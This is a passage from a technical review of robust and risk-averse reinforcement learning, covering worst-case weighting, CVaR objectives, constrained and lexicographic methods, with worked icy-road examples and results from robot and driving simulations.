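The weighted score remains useful for comparing policies that have already been computed. In *Robust Markov Decision Process*, the robust policy that lost 2.19 points of base return raised the worst-case return by only 1.16, from 85.46 to 86.62. The nominal policy therefore scores higher for any λ above about 0.35. On the icy road, the threshold was 0.96, so the same λ can favor an extremely cautious policy in one problem and the nominal policy in another.

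### Applying the weight at every step

One way to keep planning tractable is to mix the base environment and the worst case at each step instead of over whole episodes. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, do this with the contamination model. At every step, the base transition probabilities have weight 1 − R, and an adversary chooses where the remaining weight R goes. Written for rewards, the value of a state is:

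V(s) = maximum over a of [r(s, a) + γ(1 − R) × (expected V of the next state in the base environment) + γR × (lowest V of any state)]

*Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the model as suited to systems with random perturbations, attacks or outliers in the data. Learning with this model is also easy. Wang and Zou adapt Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state. Their version needs only experience from the base environment, because it computes the extra term from its current estimates. They prove that it converges to the optimal robust values as fast as ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant factor.

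Planning stays tractable because the two parts blend into a single set of transition probabilities at each step, which leaves only one expectation. Grand-Clément proves more generally that only the mean of the transition probabilities matters when they are drawn independently at every step. The problem is in general intractable, even with two possibilities, if they are drawn once and kept for the whole episode. Many rare conditions, such as heatwaves, persist across steps in this way.

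The weight R is also easy to misread because it is a per-step probability. If a designer sets R to 0.01 to allow for a 1 percent chance of trouble, a 100-step episode has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, chance of passing undisturbed, and the expected number of disturbances is one. For a building controller that acts hourly, the same R produces about 88 worst-case jumps a year. To have a 1 percent chance of any disturbance in 100 steps, the designer would need to set R to about 0.0001.

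A further weakness is that the robust policy is the one an ordinary planner would choose in the base environment with the discount factor reduced from γ to γ(1 − R). This is because the last term in the formula, γR times the lowest value, is the same whatever the policy does, and adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that runs indefinitely. *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) uses the fact that this term is constant to show that the optimal policy need not randomise. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) derives the reduced discount factor for problems with a failure state of value zero, where the last term vanishes.

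With γ = 0.99 and R = 0.01, the new discount factor is 0.9801, and the weight on a reward 100 steps ahead drops from 0.37 to 0.13. This makes the policy more short-sighted but gives it no particular reason to avoid danger, because the adversary can move it to the worst state from anywhere. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restricts the adversary to neighbouring states and proves that the values still converge. A policy can then make the worst jump less harmful by staying away from dangerous states, which is closer to what most designers would want.

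Grand-Clément also describes a model called Lightning Does not Strike Twice, which limits how often the worst case can occur. Step-by-step planning works again in this model if the state includes extra information and rewards don't depend on the next state.

### What robustness costs in linear-quadratic control

In linear-quadratic control, the cost of robustness can be worked out in detail. The next state is a linear function of the current state x and the control input u, plus disturbances, and the cost at each step is quadratic in x and u. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, include two disturbances at once, random noise w and an adversary's push δ:

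next x = Ax + Bu + w + δ

The adversary tries to raise the cost but incurs a penalty of g² × δ² for its pushes. (Lee and colleagues write γ for g, but it is not the discount factor.) The coefficient g has a similar effect to λ. When g is very large, the adversary does almost nothing and the controller approaches the nominal one. Lowering g weakens the penalty and makes the controller more robust.

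The simplest case has a single number as the state, with A = B = 1, noise of variance 1 and a cost of x² + u² per step. The controller sets u = −kx. The general solution then reduces to

P² − P = g²/(g² − 1), with k = P − 1

Without an adversary, the right-hand side is 1, so P = 1.618 and k = 0.618. For g = 2, it is 4/3, which gives P = 1.758 and k = 0.758. The robust controller pushes the state back towards zero harder. Its base cost, with noise but no adversary, is

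(1 + k²) / (1 − (1 − k)²)

Under noise, the average cost per step is 1.618 for the nominal controller and 1.673 for the robust one, a difference of 0.055, or 3.4 percent. The robust controller does better under a steady push of 1 at every step, which is as harmful to this system as any disturbance of the same average power. The state then settles at 1/k, and the cost per step is (1 + k²)/k².

| Adversary's price g | Gain k | Base cost | Cost of robustness | Cost under a steady push |
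|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.618 | 1.618 | 0 | 3.62 |
| 8 | 0.625 | 1.618 | 0.0002 | 3.56 |
| 4 | 0.647 | 1.621 | 0.003 | 3.39 |
| 2 | 0.758 | 1.673 | 0.055 | 2.74 |
| Approaching √2 | 1 | 2 | 0.382 | 2 |

At or below √2, no controller can keep the objective finite. Just above √2, the controller cancels almost the whole state at every step. Its base cost is then 24 percent higher than the nominal controller's, and its cost under a steady push is 45 percent lower.

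The first steps towards robustness raise the base cost far less. At g = 4, the base cost rises by less than 0.2 percent, while the cost under a steady push falls by 6 percent. The nominal controller minimizes a smooth base cost, so a small change in k hardly raises that cost. For large g, the change in k is proportional to 1/g² and the extra base cost is proportional to the square of that change, so the extra base cost falls as 1/g⁴. Doubling g from 4 to 8 divides it by about 17, close to the limiting factor of 16. On the icy road, by contrast, even the smallest share of slow trips reduces base return in direct proportion to that share.

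Lee and colleagues prove that the 1/g⁴ rate holds for linear systems in general, once g is large enough. With σ² as the variance of the noise, their bounds on the cost of robustness have the form

at most: constant × σ² / (g⁴ν)

at least: constant × σ²η² / g⁴

Here ν measures how well the control inputs can move the state in its least controllable direction, and η measures how strongly disturbances can move the system under the nominal controller. The upper bound on the base performance lost to robustness is small for systems that respond well to control in every direction. Systems that disturbances can easily move have a large lower bound, so they must give up more base performance to become robust. The constants also depend on the system, so the bounds describe how the loss scales but don't predict its size for a particular machine.

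A high upper bound doesn't prove that the actual cost is high, so experiments are also needed to show that poor controllability worsens the trade-off. Lee and colleagues simulated a two-part system in which the input affects the second part directly and the first only through a link of adjustable strength. As they weakened the link, the gap in base cost between the nominal and the robust controller widened. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to controllers that receive only partial, noisy measurements. In its simulations, poor controllability and poor measurements compounded each other, making the trade-off more severe.

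The trade-off can also be mild in a realistic system. In the 2022 paper, Lee and colleagues tested controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747's longitudinal flight. Under zero-mean random noise, the nominal controller did best and the robust one came close. The robust controller did best when the mean of the noise drifted slowly or when an adversary added a worst-case disturbance. The result under drifting noise is more informative, because the robust controller was not designed for that disturbance.

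## Weighting conditions by probability and by the worst share of outcomes

Xu and Mannor's weighted score combines the base environment with a single worst case, so it cannot use a building manager's knowledge that cold snaps come every winter and heatwaves every few years. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2018) places a probability distribution over the uncertainty set and maximises the average return under it, called the soft-robust objective. The designer chooses the weights, which need not match real frequencies. Putting all the weight on φ₀ gives ordinary reinforcement learning, and moving weight to harmful environments makes the policy more cautious. On the icy road, the car drives slowly once ice has more than about 4.1 percent of the weight, the same threshold as before.

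The smallest test in the paper is a choice among three careers. Founding a company earns 100,000 if it succeeds and loses 100,000 if it fails. Teaching earns 2,000 or nothing, and a middle option earns 5,000 or loses 100. All three have the same probability of success, which is 0.8 in the base model and takes five values from 0.1 to 0.8 in the uncertainty set. Expected reward is linear in that probability, so it depends only on the probability's weighted average. Founding a company has a higher expected reward than the middle option when that average exceeds about 0.51.

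Derman and colleagues drew their weights at random. In one draw, the base model got 10 percent of the weight and the average chance of success was 37 percent, which favours the middle option. In the base model, that option earns 3,980, while the company would earn 60,000. If the base model's weight rose above about 40 percent, with the other weights keeping their proportions, the weights would favour the company instead.

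In the base model, the trained soft-robust agent earned more than a worst-case agent and less than an ordinary one. This comparison is a little unfair to worst-case planning, because the middle option has a higher expected reward than teaching in all five models, so an exact worst-case planner would choose it too. The worst-case agent's low score is probably due to how it learned.

In a pole-balancing task, one weighting of the conditions produced a policy that beat the worst-case policy near the base pole length and beat the ordinary policy on longer poles. Another weighting produced a policy that performed much like the worst-case one. For a swinging pendulum, Derman and colleagues scored each policy by its best 200-episode average. This is weak evidence about safety because that average can leave out the worst episodes.

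Their method also assumes that the environment draws new transition probabilities at every visit to a state. This keeps planning easy but misrepresents a road that is icy all day, because under this assumption a skid on one bend is no evidence about the next.

### The worst share of outcomes

In any average, good outcomes can offset bad ones. Conditional value at risk leaves the good ones out: it sorts the outcomes from worst to best and averages only the worst share α. The return at the edge of that share is the value at risk, VaR_α, the lowest value z such that at least a share α of outcomes are z or lower. The definition of CVaR is then

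CVaR_α = (1/α) × integral from x = 0 to α of VaR_x

At α = 1, this is the plain average. As α approaches 0, it approaches the worst outcome.

Suppose that 1 percent of trips are icy and α is 5 percent. The worst 5 percent of trips then consists of all the icy ones and enough dry ones to make up the other 4 percent:

fast: (0.01 × (−90) + 0.04 × 10) / 0.05 = −10

slow: (0.01 × 4 + 0.04 × 6) / 0.05 = 5.6

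For any α of at least 1 percent, the fast policy scores 10 − 1/α and the slow policy scores 6 − 0.02/α. The scores are equal at α = 0.98/4, or 24.5 percent, and the slow policy scores higher at every lower α.

| Worst share α | CVaR, fast | CVaR, slow | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (plain average) | 9.0 | 5.98 | fast |
| 50% | 8.0 | 5.96 | fast |
| 24.5% | 5.92 | 5.92 | equal |
| 5% | −10 | 5.6 | slow |
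| 1% or less (worst case) | −90 | 4 | slow |

Value at risk alone would be misleading here. Fewer than 5 percent of trips are icy, so the fast policy's 5 percent value at risk is 10, and a designer who maximised this measure would choose to drive fast. In *Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik (2020) criticise percentile targets for ignoring how bad the outcomes beyond the percentile are.

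CVaR also gives little weight to conditions much rarer than α. If only one trip in a million were icy, the fast policy's 5 percent CVaR would be 9.998, so the car would drive fast. Driving slowly would have the higher CVaR only if α were below about one in 41,000.

### A worst case with a limited budget

The numbers in the table follow a simple pattern. Lowering α from 100 to 5 percent has the same effect as multiplying the probability of ice by 20, since 10 − 100 × 0.2 = −10 and 6 − 2 × 0.2 = 5.6. In general, CVaR is the lowest average that an adversary can produce by changing the probabilities within a limit:

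CVaR_α = minimum over q of the sum of q(z) × z, where q(z) ≤ p(z)/α and the q(z) add up to 1

Here p(z) is the true probability of outcome z. At α = 1, the adversary can't change the probabilities. As α shrinks, the limit loosens until the adversary can put all the probability on the worst outcome. CVaR is therefore a robust objective whose uncertainty set contains probability distributions. Unlike the plain worst case, it still depends on how likely each outcome is. It also gives some protection to a designer who can estimate those probabilities only roughly, because it allows for ice being up to 1/α times as common as expected.

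### Bad environments and bad luck

The worst share of outcomes can consist of single episodes or whole environments, and the choice can change which policy looks better. Suppose a robot works on ten equally common surfaces. Policy A slips at random in a tenth of its episodes on every surface, scoring −50 when it slips and 10 otherwise. Policy B always scores 5 on nine surfaces and −5 on the tenth. B looks better over the worst tenth of episodes, where it averages −5 and A averages −50, but A looks better on the worst surface, where it averages 4 and B averages −5.

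| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 4 | 4 |
| Worst tenth of surfaces, by expected return | 4 | −5 |
| Worst tenth of episodes | −50 | −5 |

Policy A ranks higher by environment, since its expected return is 4 on every surface, but policy B ranks higher by episode. A designer worried about an unfamiliar surface would want to rank by environment, while someone who pays for each broken robot would probably want to rank by episode.

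*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) aims to maximise the average return over the worst share ε of simulated models, ranked by expected return. In practice, its algorithm ranks single episodes. In each round it samples 240 models, runs one episode in each, and updates the policy using the episodes with the lowest returns. An episode's return can be low because the model is difficult or because of bad luck, and the method penalises both. This probably makes little difference in the paper's robot simulations, where chance enters mainly through the starting position and the policy's own random exploration.

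The main test of EPOpt uses a one-legged hopping robot. When a policy was trained at a single torso mass of 3, 6 or 9, the robot fell over if the mass changed even slightly. EPOpt drew the mass from a normal distribution centred on 6 and trained on the worst tenth of episodes. Its policy succeeded at almost every mass from 3 to 9, with almost no loss of performance at any of them.

Robustness barely reduced performance in that test. In a more demanding test, where four physical parameters varied together, lowering ε reduced the spread of returns but also slightly lowered the average. At ε = 5 percent, the mean return was 2,889, the tenth percentile was 2,633, and the fifth percentile was only 1,662. Rajeswaran and colleagues say that a return above 2,500 roughly corresponds to hopping through a whole episode without falling, so the robot probably still fell in at least one test in twenty.

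### Adding the average back

Like the pure worst case, CVaR can't separate two policies that differ only in their better outcomes. Lobo and colleagues therefore mix it with the average:

score = λ × average return + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α

(They attach λ to the CVaR term instead. Here it keeps its earlier role as the weight on ordinary performance.) They take both terms over a distribution of models, so CVaR covers the worst share of environments. With α at 5 percent, the two policies on the icy road score:

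fast: 9λ − 10(1 − λ) = 19λ − 10

slow: 5.98λ + 5.6(1 − λ) = 5.6 + 0.38λ

Driving fast scores higher only if λ exceeds about 0.84. The threshold was 0.96 when the objective used the true worst case instead of CVaR and base return instead of the average.

Lobo and colleagues prove that the mixture also equals the lowest average return an adversary can cause by changing the models' probabilities within limits. The adversary can lower a model's probability to no less than λ times its original value and raise it to no more than λ + (1 − λ)/α times. With λ = 0.5 and α = 5 percent, ice can become at most 10.5 times as likely. The lower limit prevents the adversary from removing the base environment from the calculation. The average under the original probabilities still differs from base return (9.0 against 10 for the fast policy). The designer can give the base environment more priority by raising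 its probability in the distribution.

Finding the best policy for the mixture is NP-hard. Lobo and colleagues give an exact method for small problems and an approximation that uses a rectangular uncertainty set. They tested both on a simulated farm, where the agent repeatedly chooses which pesticide to use, if any. From 300 observed transitions, they inferred 100 plausible models of how the pests multiply. The policy for the average model had the highest mean return but a significant chance of losing more than $5,000. An earlier method that optimizes a percentile of returns was more robust, but it had a lower mean return and did not account for the largest losses. Optimizing the mixture gave better combinations of mean and tail return than the earlier methods.

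In a second test, on chemotherapy schedules for simulated patients, using λ to put more weight on either the tail or the average improved the corresponding returns on the training models, as expected. This pattern did not quite hold on 50 new models. When α is 10 percent, a tail estimate from 100 models uses only ten of them, so some of the apparent control over the trade-off may be specific to those ten.

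### Why learning from the worst episodes is difficult

Policy-gradient methods run a batch of episodes and then adjust the policy so that actions with better results become more likely. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the standard version for CVaR, which sorts N episodes by return and keeps the worst αN:

update = (1/αN) × sum over kept episodes of (R − VaR_α) × (gradient of the log-probability of the actions taken)

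R is the return of the episode, and the method estimates VaR_α from the batch. This wastes most of the data. At α = 5 percent, the method learns from only 20 episodes in a batch of 400, and at 1 percent it learns from only four.

A less obvious problem is that R − VaR_α is never positive for the episodes used in each update. The updates make the actions in bad episodes less likely but never directly reinforce the actions in good ones. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success".

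They demonstrate this in a maze with a short path and a long path to a goal worth 16 points. Each step loses a point, up to a total of 32. A guard watches the short path in 20 percent of episodes and deducts a random penalty that averages 32 points. Averaged over all trips on the short path, the penalty is 6.4 points, which is less than the points lost to the extra steps on the long path. But in the worst 5 percent of trips on the short path, the penalty averages about 76 points, so the long path has the better 5 percent CVaR.

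The standard method learned neither path. Early in training, the agent took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but none of those episodes was among the worst 5 percent, so none influenced an update. The agent learned to stay away from both the guard and the goal, for a return of −32. Once all the worst episodes had the same return, R − VaR_α was zero for each and learning stopped.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that such a trap is very hard to escape. If a share β of episodes, larger than α, all have the same lowest return, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

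n × exp(−2N(β − α)²)

With α = 5 percent, β = 25 percent and 400 episodes per batch, the chance of escaping in a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches reduce it further, because a lucky sample is then less likely to push good episodes into the worst share. A stalled run can also look like a finished one. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning algorithms in general can settle on suboptimal policies without a diagnostic sign.

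### Learning from good episodes too

One remedy is to train on the ordinary average first and focus on the tail later. Rajeswaran and colleagues did this when they compared levels of ε, using all episodes for the first 100 of 200 rounds because training on the worst episodes from the start was unstable. Greenberg and colleagues lower α gradually from 1 to its target over the first 80 percent of training. Used alone, this gradual schedule failed in the maze. While α was high, the agent tried the long path successfully but learned to favor the short one, and by the time α was low it had stopped trying the long path.

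The full method, CeSoR, also makes harsh conditions more common in training and reweights the episodes to correct for this. In the maze, the agent meets the guard more often, so the short path scores poorly even while the method is still learning from good episodes. The agent learned the long path with both changes, but with harsher sampling alone it still failed to learn from successful episodes.

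CeSoR also did well in two less artificial tasks. In one, a car follows an erratic driver who brakes hard in about 4 percent of episodes. CeSoR reduced the cost in the worst 1 percent of episodes by 28 percent, and it avoided the ordinary policy's rare collisions by keeping a longer distance. The standard CVaR method did worse in the worst episodes than the ordinary policy, even though the ordinary policy doesn't try to improve them.

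The other task is to rent servers for a website where demand peaks suddenly about once in 72 hours. The ordinary policy normally kept four servers running and was slow during peaks. The standard CVaR policy kept eight running at all times. CeSoR normally kept five and added more when a peak came. It did best in the worst share of outcomes and had a better average than the standard CVaR policy. Much of what the standard method gave up in ordinary hours was therefore due to poor learning and not needed for robustness. A designer who had tried only that method would have overestimated how much ordinary performance must be given up for robustness.

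Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025), in *Return Capping*, keep every episode and reduce any return above a cap C to C. They prove that maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR if C equals the value at risk of the policy with the highest CVaR. For any policy, the worst share α of episodes contributes at most α times the policy's CVaR to the capped average, and the rest contribute at most (1 − α) × C. The policy with the highest CVaR reaches both limits, so any other policy with an equally high capped average must have the same CVaR.

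On the icy road with α = 5 percent, the right cap is 6, which is the slow policy's value at risk. The fast policy then averages 0.99 × 6 − 0.01 × 90 = 5.04, and the slow policy averages 5.98. The cap removes the reward for speed on dry roads but keeps the penalty on ice. If the cap were above about 6.95, the fast policy would have the higher average again.

The right cap depends on the policy the algorithm is trying to find, so Mead and colleagues estimate the cap from the current policy during training and never let it fall below a set minimum. They tested the method on a harder version of the maze, with no limit on the step costs, and it found the long path in all six runs. A more modern version of the standard method, which they built for comparison, found it in two of six, and the standard method never reached the goal.

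The minimum cap must be chosen carefully. In the mazes, setting it to the theoretically correct value led the agent to take the short path, apparently because that path is easier to learn. Lowering the minimum fixed this. In a simulated lunar landing, the minimum had to be based on the worst outcomes of an ordinary policy, and training that policy took another 400,000 simulated steps.

Mead and colleagues compare the methods by CVaR, but the rules of their tasks also show how much average return a cautious policy can give up. In a betting game, a player starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with an 80 percent chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest average gain, about 252 tokens, but loses all 16 in 74 percent of games. The policy with the best average result over its worst fifth of games finishes at least 16 tokens ahead about four times in five, but the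 standard CVaR method learned to bet nothing.

In the lunar landing task, landing on the right adds a random bonus that averages 70 points, with a standard deviation of 100. In the worst fifth of cases, the bonus averages about −70. A policy that lands on the left gives up about 70 points on average to avoid losing about 70 in the worst fifth of cases. Mead and colleagues exaggerated the trade-off on purpose by choosing environments where the two objectives require very different behaviour.

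### One policy with an adjustable level of caution

In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients*, Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov (2019) train a network to predict the mean and variance of future return. They treat the return as normally distributed and calculate CVaR from the mean and variance, without sorting episodes. The policy receives α as an input, so a user can make it more or less cautious after training.

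The normal distribution fits rare disasters poorly. The fast policy on the icy road has a mean of 9 and a standard deviation of about 9.95. A normal distribution with those values has a 1 percent CVaR of about −17.5, but the policy's true figure is −90. The paper's printed formula also uses α where the standard formula uses the α-quantile. If the code does the same, a setting of 2 percent subtracts about 0.8 standard deviations from the mean, instead of the 2.4 that a true 2 percent CVaR would subtract. The settings are therefore better read as degrees of caution than as exact shares of outcomes.

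They still had a large effect on driving. In a simulated merge onto a highway, under the training conditions, every setting from 0.02 to 0.6 merged successfully in all 100 trials without a collision. The more cautious settings only took longer. Tang and colleagues then made the other cars faster and more numerous:

| Setting of α | Collisions, changed traffic | Successful merges, changed traffic |
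|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0–1% | 1–7% |
| 0.3 | 0–1% | 43–57% |
| 0.6 | 0–2% | 70–94% |
| 1.0 | 8–18% | 76–92% |

At the most cautious setting, the car avoided collisions by almost never merging. At 0.6, it had nearly as few collisions and completed most merges. In a left turn across traffic, the car completed every turn without a collision at settings of 0.02 and 0.1, even in the changed conditions, so how much caution lowered the success rate depended heavily on the manoeuvre. Tang and colleagues had first tried to make the car safer by raising the collision penalty from 50 to as much as 1,000 points, but the car then often did not attempt the manoeuvre.

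## Setting a limit on one goal and optimising the other

A penalty or a weight is an indirect way to ask for safety. A designer can instead state the requirement as a number of points and let the algorithm find the weight. The requirement can be a floor b under the base return:

maximise over π the worst-case return, subject to base return ≥ b

Or it can be a floor d under the worst-case return:

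maximise over π the base return, subject to worst-case return ≥ d

In the icy-road example, a car that drives fast on a random share q of trips has a base return of 6 + 4q and an expected return on ice of 4 − 94q. If the base return must be at least 9, q must be at least 0.75, and the best worst-case return is −66.5. Requiring a worst-case return of at least −66.5 and maximising the base return gives the same policy. Both methods reach the same points on this trade-off curve, so the choice depends mostly on which minimum the designer can justify.

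A floor on the base return is easier to set and check than a floor on the worst-case return. The best base return is 10, so a floor of 9 limits the loss in base return to 1, and test drives on dry roads will show whether the car meets it. Checking a worst-case floor requires finding the worst environment in the uncertainty set. A worst-case floor may also be impossible to meet. No policy scores more than 4 on ice, so none can meet a floor of 5. But if a crash on ice could kill someone, the floor should be on the worst-case return, because a base floor doesn't guarantee any minimum return on ice.

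### What an expected-value limit permits

A car that meets the base floor of 9 scores an average of −66.5 on icy trips. It drives fast on three icy trips out of four, scoring −90 each time, and scores 4 on the other. If 1 percent of trips are icy, it drives fast on ice 7.5 times in every 1,000 trips.

Even a strict-sounding worst-case floor allows disasters. The car can meet a floor of 0 by driving fast on 4/94 of its trips, or about 4.3 percent, and each of those trips scores −90 if the road is icy. Driving fast that often raises the base return only from 6 to 6.17. A floor of 0 on the 5 percent CVaR of icy trips would be much tighter, allowing the car to drive fast on only about 0.2 percent of trips.

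Bruyère, Filiot and colleagues (2013), in *Meet Your Expectations With Guarantees*, set a stricter limit that must hold for every outcome. They look for a strategy that meets a fixed requirement against a fully hostile environment and also has a higher expected value under a given random model. For long-run average payoffs and shortest-path problems, they show how to decide whether a strategy with finite memory can do both, and how to build one. On the icy road, guaranteeing a return of at least −50 on every trip rules out driving fast and gives a base return of 6. Requiring only an expected return of at least −50 would let the car drive fast on 57 percent of trips and raise the base return to 8.3.

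### Raising the multiplier when the policy breaks the limit

The standard way to learn under a limit is to turn it into a weighted score with an adjustable weight μ, known as a Lagrange multiplier. For a worst-case floor d, the score is

base return + μ × (worst-case return − d)

For any fixed μ above zero, this ranks policies in the same order as the weighted score λ × base return + (1 − λ) × worst-case return, with μ = (1 − λ)/λ. The difference is that μ now changes during training. After each round of learning, the algorithm sets

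μ ← the larger of 0 and μ + step size × (d − worst-case return)

The multiplier rises while the policy is below the floor and falls while it is above.

Suppose the floor is −5.4, the step size is 0.0001, and in each round the car learns the best speed for the current μ. Leaving out the constant, driving fast scores 10 − 90μ and driving slowly scores 6 + 4μ, so the car slows down once μ passes 4/94, or about 0.0426.

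| Round | μ at the start of the round | Speed | Return on ice | Change in μ per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | rises from 0 to 0.0423 | fast | −90 | +0.00846 |
| 7–15 | falls from 0.0508 to 0.0432 | slow | 4 | −0.00094 |
| 16 | 0.0423 | fast | −90 | +0.00846 |
| 17–25 | falls from 0.0508 to 0.0432 | slow | 4 | −0.00094 |

From round 7 on, the pattern repeats every ten rounds, with one fast round and nine slow ones. Over a cycle, the base return averages 6.4 and the return on ice averages −5.4, exactly the returns of the best policy that meets the floor. But the policy from any single round is wrong. A designer who stopped after round 16 would have a car that always drives fast. To get the right mixture, the designer has to keep the policies from a whole cycle and pick one at random before each trip. A neural network's policy changes more gradually than this car's, but the last one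 can still be on the wrong side of the limit.

If the floor is impossible to meet, the multiplier μ keeps rising. With a floor of 5, the car would drive slowly for ever, which is harmless here. In a larger problem, the base return would no longer influence the policy.

### Limiting the gap between the two returns

In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) maximise the base return and adjust a multiplier to protect the worst case. Their experiments test only corrupted observations. An adversary shifts each number the policy receives by up to a fixed amount, but the simulated robots and the ground they run on never change. The results therefore show how well the multiplier works, but are at best indirect evidence about conditions such as ice or heatwaves.

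Earlier methods for this problem add a robustness penalty with a fixed weight, which researchers usually find by trying many values. Andam and colleagues point out that this amounts to the Lagrangian method with a frozen multiplier. They tried two kinds of limit with a moving one. One method requires each new policy's worst-case return to be at least as high as the previous policy's. The other methods limit the gap between the two returns to a fraction η of the base return:

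base return − worst-case return ≤ η × |base return|

With η = 0.1, a policy may lose at most 10 percent of its return under attack.

During training, the algorithm uses an upper bound on the gap, because measuring the worst-case return directly would require training an attacker at every step. The simplest version of the bound multiplies a constant by the average distance between the policy's action probabilities on the true observation and on the worst corrupted one. The constant is 2 × (largest reward)/(1 − γ)². For rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, it equals 20,000, although no discounted return can exceed 100. Enforcing the bound as written would therefore force the policy to act almost identically on true and corrupted observations. To avoid this, Andam and colleagues estimate the largest reward from recent data, rescale the updates so that the penalty can't outweigh the return,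 and drop a term for the change from one policy to the next. They acknowledge that dropping this term can lead to violations of the limit.

Each method was tested on each robot against 2,328 trained attackers with different settings. The table compares a penalty with a fixed weight to the same penalty with a gap limit. The tolerances are the settings whose scores match the main results.

| Robot | Method | Return without attack | Lowest return across three types of attack | Loss under attack |
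|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Fixed weight | 4,903 | 3,796 | 23% |
| HalfCheetah | Gap limit, η = 50% | 4,983 | 4,802 | 4% |
| Hopper | Fixed weight | 3,555 | 1,129 | 68% |
| Hopper | Gap limit, η = 20% | 2,276 | 1,074 | 53% |
| Walker2d | Fixed weight | 6,129 | 401 | 93% |
| Walker2d | Gap limit, η = 10% | 5,763 | 3,866 | 33% |

On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, the gap limit lowered the return without attack by 6 percent and raised the return under attack almost tenfold. It improved both returns on HalfCheetah and lowered both on Hopper, a one-legged robot, though Hopper's returns varied so much between episodes that the small difference under attack means little.

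The tolerances did not work as limits. The Hopper policy lost 53 percent of its return under attack with a tolerance of 20 percent, and the Walker2d policy lost 33 percent with a tolerance of 10 percent. The comparison is rough because the limit applies to discounted return, while the tests measured the return of whole episodes. A tighter tolerance also did not reliably produce a more robust policy. For another of the gap-limit methods, the return of HalfCheetah under one type of attack was 888 with a tolerance of 10 percent and 4,680 with 20 percent. The method of Andam and colleagues avoids the search for a good weight but still requires a search for a good tolerance.

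A more basic weakness of a gap limit is that, even when enforced perfectly, it can rule out a policy that is better in both conditions. Suppose that the car on the icy road can also crawl, for a return of 3 on either surface. Driving slowly returns 6 on dry roads and 4 on ice, but its gap of 2 is a third of its base return, so it breaks a 20 percent limit. Crawling meets the limit because its gap is zero. The best policy within the limit crawls on 57 percent of trips and drives slowly on the rest, for returns of about 4.3 on dry roads and 3.4 on ice, both lower than if the car always drove slowly. A floor under the worst-case return doesn't have this problem, because losing base return never helps a policy to meet it.

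### Allowing a fixed loss on the more important goal

A base floor of 9 makes sense only to someone who knows that the best base return is about 10. Before training, a designer often has no idea what the best return is. Lexicographic methods set the floor relative to whatever the learner turns out to achieve. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the approach for any ordered list of goals. With two goals and a tolerance ε, it becomes

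maximise the second return, subject to first return ≥ (highest possible first return) − ε

A designer could solve this in two stages, but the policy-gradient method of Skalse and colleagues runs both stages at once. The learner takes larger steps on the first goal and keeps an estimate of the best return it has reached. It takes smaller steps to improve the second goal, and raises a multiplier whenever the return on the first goal drops too far below the estimate. They prove that this converges to the same kind of solution as the two-stage approach, provided the underlying learning algorithm converges.

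The order of the goals strongly affects how the car drives. If the base return comes first and the tolerance is 1 point, the car drives fast on 75 percent of trips and averages a return of −66.5 on ice. If the worst-case return comes first with the same tolerance, the car drives fast on only 1.1 percent of trips and averages 6.04 on dry roads and 3 on ice.

The effect of the tolerance also depends on whether it applies to the whole return or to each decision. Skalse and colleagues describe another version, based on Q-learning, that discards every action whose estimated return is more than τ below the best and then chooses among the rest by the second goal. Small losses at each decision can add up to a total approaching τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 per decision could lower the return by 10 points.

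Jarne Ornia and colleagues apply the policy-gradient method to noisy observations. The first goal is a high return in the noise-free environment, and the second is to make the policy's action probabilities change less when noise changes the observation. They measure robustness by the return lost to noise, so a policy that ignores its observations counts as perfectly robust, even if its return is low. The crawling car had the same advantage, but here the tolerance on the first goal keeps the learner from exploiting it.

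They tested the method on small grid worlds where a wrong step can end the episode, and set the tolerance to keep the noise-free return close to its best. The table gives the median of ten training runs for PPO, a common learning algorithm, and for the lexicographic version trained with uniform noise.

| Task | PPO, no noise | PPO, uniform noise | Lexicographic, no noise | Lexicographic, uniform noise |
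|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in a lava wall | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Several lava crossings | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Moving obstacles | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

The lexicographic version lost at most 0.02 without noise and gained between 0.15 and 0.54 with it. These are large gains for a very small loss, but the tests used the same kind of noise as the training.

Penalising every change in behaviour is stricter than necessary, since some changes are harmless. Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tried penalising only the changes that lower the expected return, using a different learning algorithm, A2C. On the task with moving obstacles, this raised the return under uniform noise from 0.27 to 0.56, while penalising every change raised it to between 0.43 and 0.45. The return without noise stayed at 0.91, while the stricter penalties lowered it to between 0.88 and 0.89.

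### When no multiplier gives the right policy

The Lagrangian method relies on strong duality, which means that for some value of the multiplier, the best weighted score equals the best return any policy can achieve within the limit. Strong duality holds under mild conditions in ordinary constrained reinforcement learning, where the transition probabilities are fixed, but it can fail when they are uncertain, as Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*.

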